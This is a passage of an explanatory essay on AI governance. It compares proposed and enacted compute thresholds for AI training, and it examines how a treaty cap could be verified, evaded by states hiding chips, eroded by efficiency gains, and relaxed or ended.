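where tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

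An inspector could check such a figure against the hardware. DeepSeek also reported using about 2.7 million chip-hours for this training. Dividing the operations by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed, which is plausible for a large run. A developer that had secretly used ten times as much data would have to claim an impossible speed or hide most of its chip-hours.

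Large training runs also need hardware that other governments may be able to detect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites earlier research that describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that governments can find it, deny it to others and measure it. They can't easily do any of this with software, which anyone can copy and send abroad at almost no cost.

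Aguirre (2025), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to control because manufacturers can build locks into them. A lock could switch a chip off outside an approved location, restrict which other chips it connects to, or stop it when a licence runs out. These locks are not ready for use against a hostile government. Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take another two to five years to develop, so their draft relies at first on inspectors with physical access to the chips.

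Compute is also a fallback, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, explained why in a separate post on its thresholds. Developers can use small experiments to predict a larger model's score at guessing the next piece of text, but MIRI points out that this score has no known relationship to skills such as doing AI research. The predictions also assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving quickly. A developer can test the finished model, but by then a dangerous model would already exist.

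### What the count leaves out

Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Either proxy can fail. Sara Hooker made an early version of this criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the link between compute and performance is an observed pattern that may not last. That year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds only as an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look.

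One gap is post-training, the further training after a model's main run. For example, a developer may have the model attempt programming problems and reward correct solutions. Post-training can make a model much more capable with much less compute than the main run. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Someone who starts from a downloaded model does not need to do a large new training run.

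Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower cap for further training of existing models. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* instead adds the compute used in further training to the original model's total. His rule would forbid any further training of a model already at the cap, while the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow modest changes even to models above it.

A limit on training also does not cover inference, the computing used to run a finished model. A model can solve harder problems if it works through them at length or tries many answers and picks the best. A developer can also run thousands of copies at once. Aguirre therefore proposes limiting an AI system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

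Distillation, training one model on the output of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes improving smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with the help of its R1 model. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a model with 32 billion parameters on them once would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in any of the main proposals.

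*Keep the Future Human* covers distillation in its counting rule by including the compute that went into any training data produced by another model. This could work in principle, but an inspector would need to know where every dataset came from. Distillation is also a smaller problem for a compute cap than it first seems, because the smaller model mostly learns what the stronger one can already do. It therefore spreads dangerous skills more than it creates new ones.

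Compute thresholds can be too strict or too loose for specialised models. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which by the same formula took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is above the strictest proposed cap but well below the thresholds in current law. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, but an inspector could not verify this by counting operations alone.

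The American executive order of 2023 set two compute thresholds, 10^26 FLOP for general models and 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body of their proposed treaty exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the compute cap.

Other measures have drawbacks too. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals to limit a model's parameter count, training data quality or expected capabilities. Parameter count tends to rise with compute and is harder to monitor. Data quality has no agreed measure. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to include expected capabilities, concedes that they are hard to predict. Compute is therefore the most practical measure for a limit that must apply before training, but a treaty based only on training compute would leave out much of what makes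 a model dangerous.

### Five proposals

The drafts by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues give their own numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) designs a "pause button" for training the most advanced models, and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) sets out a longer plan. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's numbers for those two plans. The last row is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend at the end of their review.

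| Proposal | Cap on training | Trigger | Limits on chips or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Clusters above 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Cap at 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^17 |
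| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (report) | Cap at 10^20 FLOP/s; report from 10^18 |
| Scholefield and colleagues | None | Number left open (audits, with power to pause) | None |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe Aguirre's trigger as a licensing requirement, but Aguirre proposes only reporting at that level. His proposed licences are separate, with tiers based on capability.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's models but would stop developers from training new ones on the same scale. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP, although neither was among the largest models of its time. The draft sets the cap this low for fear that a developer could create superintelligence without knowing beforehand that it would. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff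 an unknown distance away, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also assumes that an agreement would take a year or two to come into effect, by which time developers could do more with 10^24 FLOP. MIRI acknowledges that even this cap is a gamble, because nobody knows whether 10^24 FLOP is too little to create superintelligence.

The same draft also sets demanding conditions for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Before the run, a developer would have to report all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft restricts copying and forbids inspectors to remove data, but American and Chinese companies would still have to show their methods to the other country's officials. Monitoring would therefore expose secrets, as it did in military inspections.

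The 10^25 FLOP cap proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow a training run three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, but not one the size of GPT-4's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop training at the frontier, because they believe the danger comes from scale, while leaving smaller developers alone.

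The caps of 10^27 FLOP have a narrower purpose. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cap would have allowed a run about twice as large. Compute for the largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of 2026 have passed 10^27 FLOP, but developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

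Aguirre intends his cap to prevent a runaway process that ends in superintelligence. He doubts that a compute limit would prevent a disruptive AGI unless the limit was quite low, and relies on legal liability and safety regulation to control that risk. Miotti and colleagues also combine their cap with licences for smaller models. The gap between 10^24 and 10^27 therefore partly reflects how much each plan relies on other rules.

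A proposed threshold may also reflect how quickly the industry has grown. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as about the size of ChatGPT. Two years later, Miotti and colleagues proposed a cap a thousand times higher. Larger models had become normal by then, which seems a more likely reason for the change than new evidence about where the danger begins.

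Scholefield and colleagues would leave the compute threshold to public AI safety institutes, which would set and revise it. Auditors would test each model above the threshold during development and check the developer's security and safety practices. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure that development paused. The plan covers misuse and malfunction as well as loss of control. It would permit a model of any size that passed its audits.

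This makes the treaty less strict for a developer that can satisfy the auditors, but it puts a heavy burden on the auditors. Scholefield and colleagues admit that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. The institute in the developer's home country would probably run the most sensitive tests. China would therefore have to trust an American institute to stop an American company, and vice versa.

### Triggers in current law

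Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger obligations and do not cap training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and requires large developers to publish their safety plans. New York has adopted a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it has not yet taken effect.

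The European trigger and the cap proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues are both set at 10^25 FLOP, but a company can still sell a model that exceeds the European trigger.

A party gives up little under a reporting trigger, so governments and companies can accept one even at a level that many models exceed. Developers and their governments also have much less reason to cheat than they would under a cap at the same level, since a developer gains little by hiding a model that it may legally build. Moderate fines may be enough to make developers comply.

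Errors also do less harm under a trigger than under a cap. If a harmless model crosses a trigger, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, whereas a cap would deprive the public of the model. Heim and Koessler's "initial filter" argument is therefore a good defence of compute triggers but a weaker one of compute caps.

But a reporting requirement does not prevent a developer from training a dangerous model. If a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, a report after training comes too late. The trigger proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring approval before training, so it is stricter than the laws in what it requires as well as in its compute threshold.

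One reader of MIRI's post warned that governments might reject a cap of 10^24 FLOP because current laws do not treat models of that size as frontier models. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI replied that its post was meant to supply the safety analysis. The thresholds in current laws help in judging what governments might accept, but they are weak evidence that 10^24 is too low for a cap, because lawmakers set them to decide when developers should report, not when they should stop.

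### Three enforcement problems

A cap needs enforcement against parties with a strong reason to break it. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten divided enforcement into three problems and examined how each changes as the threshold falls. Their principle is that inspectors must control all computing capacity large enough to break the agreement.

The first problem is preventing escape from control, where known chips are used for forbidden work. Inspectors could watch the chips with cameras, measure the power and data flowing through the building, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If doubts remained, they could cut the power. A lower threshold makes monitoring more expensive because more sites need it, but it doesn't make an individual chip harder to watch.

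Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means ensuring that new chips go only to monitored buildings. Few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could therefore register every chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored building. If the threshold fell far enough, simpler chips would be enough to break the agreement, and a secret factory might become feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

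Detecting hidden capacity means finding undeclared chips. If inspectors could track all new chips, they would need to search only for those that existed when the agreement began. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and located the buildings that housed 15% of them. Governments could find more, because Epoch AI used public information and looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips, more than three-quarters of them, to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

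As the threshold falls, this third problem becomes unmanageable before the other two. Satellites can reliably recognise data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, partly because these sites need large outdoor cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. One estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the worldwide number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. The same researchers put the number above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000.

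The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Concealment would make detection less likely at every size, and they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

A review of eight proposals found that most attention had gone to preventing escape. Drafters have therefore worked hardest on supervising known chips, although hidden ones are likely to be the weak point of a strict cap. The review covers only technical feasibility, not how China and the United States would check each other or what would happen after inspectors found a breach. Its last resort, shutting a site down, also depends on the host government letting inspectors in.

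### How long a cluster needs

Koopmanschap and Barten express the enforcement breaking point for satellites as a number of chips. Below that number, satellites no longer find hidden sites reliably. The proposed caps are in FLOP, so to compare the two we need to know how fast the chips work and how long they could run.

The table assumes that every chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, and that all of them work on one training run without interruption.

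| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9½ months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

The shorter time mentioned earlier, two years for 16 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP, matches the calculation by Scher and colleagues. They assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use a shorter number format, in which an H100 is twice as fast. Better chips would also shorten all these times.

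If a hidden training run could last a year before someone talked or the project became obsolete, 10,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in that time. The enforcement breaking point would therefore be a little above 10^26 FLOP if satellites were the only way to find hidden sites. A site too small for satellites to recognise reliably could break a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP within the year, but not a cap of 10^27.

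A strict cap therefore cannot depend on finding buildings in overhead imagery. Scher and colleagues would require countries to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility within 120 days. They would also use sales records, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. If all this worked perfectly, no unmonitored cluster would have more than 16 H100s, which would produce only 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is below the main cap, but the same chips could reach the lower cap on further training of existing models in six months.

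MIRI admits that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring when it chose its thresholds. Another reader of the post objected that enforceability should be a central consideration. If superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, a single H100 could perform that computation in little more than a day, and no treaty could prevent it. This is a fair objection to relying on compute limits if superintelligence needs so little compute. It does not show that a higher cap would be safer otherwise, because an enforceable cap is of little use if the danger begins below it.

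The value of a strict cap also depends on how far the dangerous level is from the cap. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would cross a cap of 10^24 in three days but need another nine and a half months to reach the dangerous level, which would give investigators time to find it. Under a cap of 10^27, a developer could reach the same level legally in a declared data centre. If danger begins at 10^28 instead, the looser cap leaves a large safety margin, since even 100,000 chips would need about seven years to get from the cap to the dangerous level. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and researchers expect the dangerous level to fall as algorithms improve.

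Declared data centres create a further problem for every cap, because a treaty that lets people use existing models must leave the chips in place. If the owner of a million H100s switched them all from running these models to training, the chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes and 10^27 in a month. Inspectors would have to notice the change during the training run, and a government that had decided to break the treaty could expel them first.

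Scher and colleagues recognise that this may make the breakout time too short. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They decided against dismantling them because it would also end the safe use of existing AI, and they rely instead on close monitoring and on governments being willing to respond.

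## How the safety margin of an AI limit shrinks over time

The safety margin under a compute cap can shrink even if every party complies and the cap stays the same. A 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as it did in 1974, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The world's stock of chips also keeps growing, and AI systems do a growing share of AI research.

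### The same capability for less compute

Developers get more out of each operation by improving their algorithms, model designs and data. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. This estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. Other estimates of the yearly gain are higher, at about 6 times and 16 to 60 times.

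Some of this spread probably comes from definitions. Narrow estimates include only gains from better algorithms, while broad ones measure how much less compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model, so they also include gains from better data and from training on a stronger model's output. The broad measure matters more for a treaty, because a violator can use all of these methods.

The time it takes for the compute requirement to fall tenfold is

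years = 1 / log₁₀(yearly gain)

The table applies this to the published rates. The third column assumes that the dangerous level is a hundred times the cap when the treaty begins. The last column gives the time until a cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that governments keep lowering it so that it always permits the same capability. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored, can perform that many operations in a year.

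| Yearly gain | Tenfold fall in compute needed | Hundredfold safety margin gone | Cap falls within reach of 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 18 months |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13½ months | 5 months |

Lowering the cap therefore solves only part of the problem, because inspectors must then look for smaller clusters. With a threefold gain each year, the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

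Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which a yearly average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If efficiency improved steadily, governments would see the cap becoming obsolete and have time to respond, but a discovery like the transformer might come without warning. An approach to AI that didn't rely on today's methods might need far less compute from the start.

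This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. It would ban work on better AI chips and on making general-purpose AI more capable or easier to train, but not work on uses such as drug discovery. In training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only techniques from an approved list. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that worry them. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

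The rates in the table apply when companies pay thousands of people to raise them, so a research ban should lower them, though nobody knows by how much. A large research programme would be hard to hide, but a few people with ordinary computers might not be, and one person can carry a new algorithm across a border. The draft assumes that some progress will continue, so its technical body would test legally trained models to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve.

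### More chips, and AI that does research

Efficiency gains reduce the work a cheat has to do, and more chips let the cheat do it faster, just as extra centrifuges speed up uranium enrichment. The draft treaty lets factories keep making AI chips as long as they deliver them to monitored sites. If the stock of chips doubled every six months and efficiency tripled each year, a training run that takes a month today would, a year from now, take about two and a half days. That would require all the chips to work on the run together, which a government that had decided to break the treaty could arrange.

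AI research assistants make the last part of the path to a dangerous system the fastest. In the scenario Gan uses, AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field, and by the end research is ten times as fast for the same compute. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three. A limit set halfway through that gain would leave only those three months, just as uranium enriched to 20% is much closer to weapons grade than it sounds.

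In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to contribute much to superintelligence. They warned that once a model can do a substantial share of AI research, a treaty must control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Use is harder to monitor than training because an inspector must find out what a running model is doing, not just whether a training run is under way.

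### A pause with a clock

Gan gives the most explicit account of how growing compute affects an agreement. In Gan's scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Gan asks what happens if the follower secretly resumes improving its AI.

The follower can advance through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. Suppose the follower's own research adds a steady amount *a* each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of a gap that begins at *G*. The follower then draws level with a halted leader after

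catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Gan chooses the numbers so that catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, with diffusion providing 81% of the follower's initial progress. This is longer than the original six-month lead because the follower must close the last part of the gap mostly on its own.

In the model, however, the follower's own research is faster the later it starts, because compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause and quadrupling the compute used in research doubles its speed. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The gap between the two countries is the same as on the first day, but the follower can close it in less time.

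| Secret programme starts in month | Catch-up time | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Value of the pause to each country after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last two columns come from a game in which each country decides whether to keep its commitment to pause. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both advance, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0.

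Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own programme, which turns the cheat's 3.2 into 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery within the catch-up time reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

If the catch-up time is shorter, inspectors must reach this 32% sooner, so they have to look harder each month. But the pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs each country no more than the 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0) it gains from pausing.

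In the example, the countries can afford enough inspection to discover breaches at a rate of at most 0.056 a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of discovering a breach. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that the pause no longer holds. Inspectors could still deter a breach in month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay them.

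If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds until month 31.8. The example ends there because the scheduled restart is by then too close for a secret programme to catch up first. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause can't begin. Speed of response also matters, because a leader that needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm can rely on the pause only until month 10.9.

### How much weight the example can bear

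The dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs, and says that no evidence guides the values governments would place on survival and on control of AI. The six-month doubling of compute is also an assumption. If compute doubled every three months, the pause would fail in month 10.9 instead of 18.9. The model shows only that if compute grows during a pause and nothing else changes, the time to respond shrinks until it is too short.

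This standard of deterrence is low for a technology where one secret success could be catastrophic, though it might be tolerable for tariffs. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheats still succeeds about 68% of the time. The threat deters a government with these payoffs because the chance of success isn't worth the risk, but a government that valued winning more, or misjudged the odds, could cheat and would probably get away with it. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which the two countries could not afford. Even if they spent their entire gain from the pause on inspectors, a programme begun on the first day would succeed about half the time.

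The result also depends on how similar the two countries are. In the main example, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, which is probably too little to represent China. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The pause could not start in that case unless monitoring became cheaper, though halving its cost would be enough.

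A more basic doubt is how much a government would gain by cheating. In the model, being overtaken during the pause counts as a strategic defeat for the leader. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. As Gan acknowledges, a secret advance is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis. Governments that cared only about who reaches the final level first would have less reason to cheat, and the clock would matter less.

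Negotiators could extend the pause by requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research. This makes the pause more valuable, so in the example it lasts until month 25.5. They could also freeze the stock of chips. In the model, the catch-up time falls only because compute keeps growing, so a freeze would stop the decline, but it would also forgo the useful work that new chips could do.

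### Setting the limit by breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, an advocate of an AI pause proposed defining the limit by breakout time, the measure used in the 2015 Iran deal. Governments would forbid any level of AI from which a skilled, well-funded team could reach a dangerous level in less than two to three years. AI would count as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The advocate chose a long period because the estimate might be badly wrong, and wants at least one year to remain if it is.

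Governments could reach the target breakout time by limiting models, chips or both. Allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave the same breakout time as allowing an older model with twice as many. Governments could also lower the limit at short notice. If someone leaked a 20% more efficient training method, the supervising authority might lower the limit to the next-best permitted model and order developers to delete the best one.

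Choosing a limit by breakout time is more sensible than asking only whether the permitted models are safe, because a harmless model can still shorten the path to a dangerous one. But the proposal assumes that somebody can estimate the breakout time and that states would accept deletion.

With uranium, specialists at least know how much enrichment work remains. Nobody knows this for AI, which makes the safety margin much harder to estimate. Gan cites published forecasts of the time from automated engineering to AI that outdoes every human expert. The middle estimates are 9 to 18 months, but each forecaster also gives a one-in-ten chance that it will take longer than some upper figure, which ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Negotiators who disagreed by that much could defend almost any limit.

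Breakout time guided the negotiators of the Iran deal without appearing in its text, and it could still guide the negotiators of an AI agreement in the same way. The agreement could state its limits in FLOP and chips, and negotiators could use estimates of breakout time to decide when to lower them. The estimates would be no more accurate, but a disagreement about them would not become a dispute about whether someone had broken the treaty.

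The second premise matters because the author believes AI could fully improve itself within one to two years at the current pace. A pause at today's level would miss the target, so the author suggests deleting the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion can set the starting point back only as far as the best model that anyone can already download, which the author estimates is six to eight months behind. That would extend the one to two years to between one and a half and a little over two and a half years. Most of this range still falls short of the target or barely meets it, so limits on chips and research would have to provide the remaining time.

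States have agreed to destroy valuable weapons before, including battleships and nuclear missiles, but inspectors could count those and watch their destruction. Deleting AI models would be harder to verify, because the weights of even a very large model fit on a few disk drives and no inspector can prove that no copy survives. A hidden copy is of limited use without many chips to run it on, and inspectors can look for the chips, but some doubt would remain. Deletion would also set some states back more than others. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Deleting the leading models would erase most of that lead, and it is hard to see why the United States would agree unless it feared its own models more than losing the advantage.

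### Who may move the limit, and who may end it

If a limit has to fall as AI improves, someone must have the power to lower it. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of a technical body change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

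Finke asks how a compute limit should be relaxed or ended once it is no longer needed. Finke's starting point is that such a limit doesn't pause AI by itself, since data and algorithms continue to improve under it. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveys sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Finke's recommendation |
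|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with an optional extension of two |
| Who proposes changes | The technical body | A new organisation, founded during the five years |
| Who decides | The United States and China, and any later council members, each with a veto | All parties, or a group they choose in advance |
| Fastest change | At once, for 30 days | None proposed |
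| If nobody agrees | The existing limit stays | The agreement ends |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |

The draft is fast enough for an emergency, but its veto protects the looser cap. If China or the United States objects to a lower cap, the old one returns after 30 days, and it permits more capability every month. At a gain of 3 times a year, a fixed cap would become 27 times looser in practice over the three years between review conferences. Drafters could reverse this default, as the Iran deal did with its sanctions, by having the cap fall by a set amount every year unless the council voted to keep it unchanged. A country that opposed further tightening would then need its rival's consent.

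But that would make the treaty harder to sign. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will want a way out, and a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. The veto lets the United States and China join without fearing that others will tighten the limit against their will for more than a month. Other countries have no such protection. They may recommend amendments, but they are all bound by any the council adopts. A country close to the AI frontier might well refuse to give two others this power.

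Finke would judge any condition for relaxing the limit by four criteria, in this order: whether it reflects the real risk, how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge safety better, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled. A rule that relaxes the limit after some years without serious AI incidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the limit a reason to stage an incident.

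The recommendation postpones the problem by applying the limit from the first day, while a new organisation works out what would make further development safe, including protection against rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept its conditions within five years or, with an extension, seven. This gives them time to learn, but a party that wants to resume development could simply accept nothing and wait for the limit to end. Companies could also prepare for the end date. If compute kept doubling every six months, they would have about a thousand times as much after a five-year pause as when it began. Finke therefore prefers to raise the limit in steps.

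The two notice periods address different risks. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that can leave on four months' notice could still respond. Scher and colleagues worry more about the member that leaves. During its twelve months of notice, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and afterwards other countries could still use force against any attempt to build superintelligence. A state that left the treaty would therefore still be held to the limit. This serves the treaty's purpose, but a great power would weigh it before signing.

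### Would China sign and cheat?

Sceptics object that China would sign an AI agreement and secretly break it while American companies obeyed. The usual reply is that arms control doesn't depend on trust. In Gan's model, both countries would cheat if nobody were watching, but the pause holds as long as each expects cheating to be discovered and answered. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, likewise sets the aim of making serious cheating "detectable early enough to answer". Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft lets both run their own verification and receive everything the technical body learns.

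The charge is strongest against an agreement without inspectors, like the one on biological weapons that the Soviet Union signed and violated, but it keeps some force even with inspectors. American companies face courts, a free press and employees who may talk, so a secret American programme would probably come to light sooner than a Chinese one under the same inspection rules. In Gan's model, both countries pay for the same intensity of monitoring, and the country that is harder to deter determines how much they need. American companies might therefore have to accept far more intrusion than their own compliance requires. The model includes only the resources spent on monitoring and omits the danger, stressed by Coe and Vaynman, that it could show a rival where to strike.

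Inspectors must also find a forbidden training run before someone has trained and copied the model because, as Daley points out, finding it later provides information but no warning. They would need continuous records from the chips, a rapid procedure for following up suspicions, and penalties the parties had agreed in advance.

The response to cheating is the weakest part of the reply. A country that catches its rival cheating has to be willing to restart its own programme, and the more it fears AI, the less willing it will be. In the scenario behind Gan's model, an unrestrained race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader believed that figure, it would rather keep waiting than join the race, and a follower that knew this would not be deterred. Safety research makes the threat credible again after about six months of the pause, but at the ordinary cost of monitoring, the agreement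 then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A response that does not involve racing avoids this problem, and the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, attacks on data centres. These measures risk war between nuclear powers, so a cheat might doubt that threat as well.

### Warning without a cap

The United States and China could agree to a less strict measure. Daley describes an agreement under which each would declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began and let a joint body monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. The threshold would trigger this oversight, which would be meant to keep either government from being unpleasantly surprised and reacting hastily.

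Like any trigger, this gives a country less reason to cheat than a cap would. As training became more efficient, runs below the trigger could produce models that the parties had meant to hear about. But the parties should find it easier to agree to lower a trigger than a cap, because lowering a trigger takes away nobody's right to train.

Governments would still disagree about how much to reveal. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, and Daley notes that neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspecting. AI could worsen such disputes. Better analysis helps inspectors detect a hidden training run, but it also lets them infer more about a rival's laboratories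 from the same records. The inspected country then releases less, and the other side, left more uncertain, asks for more access.

To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and joint tests of those systems before negotiators commit to fixed positions. Nobody has shown that such systems can do this against a hostile state. Scientists spent two decades on similar joint work for the nuclear test ban, far longer than any period in this section's tables.

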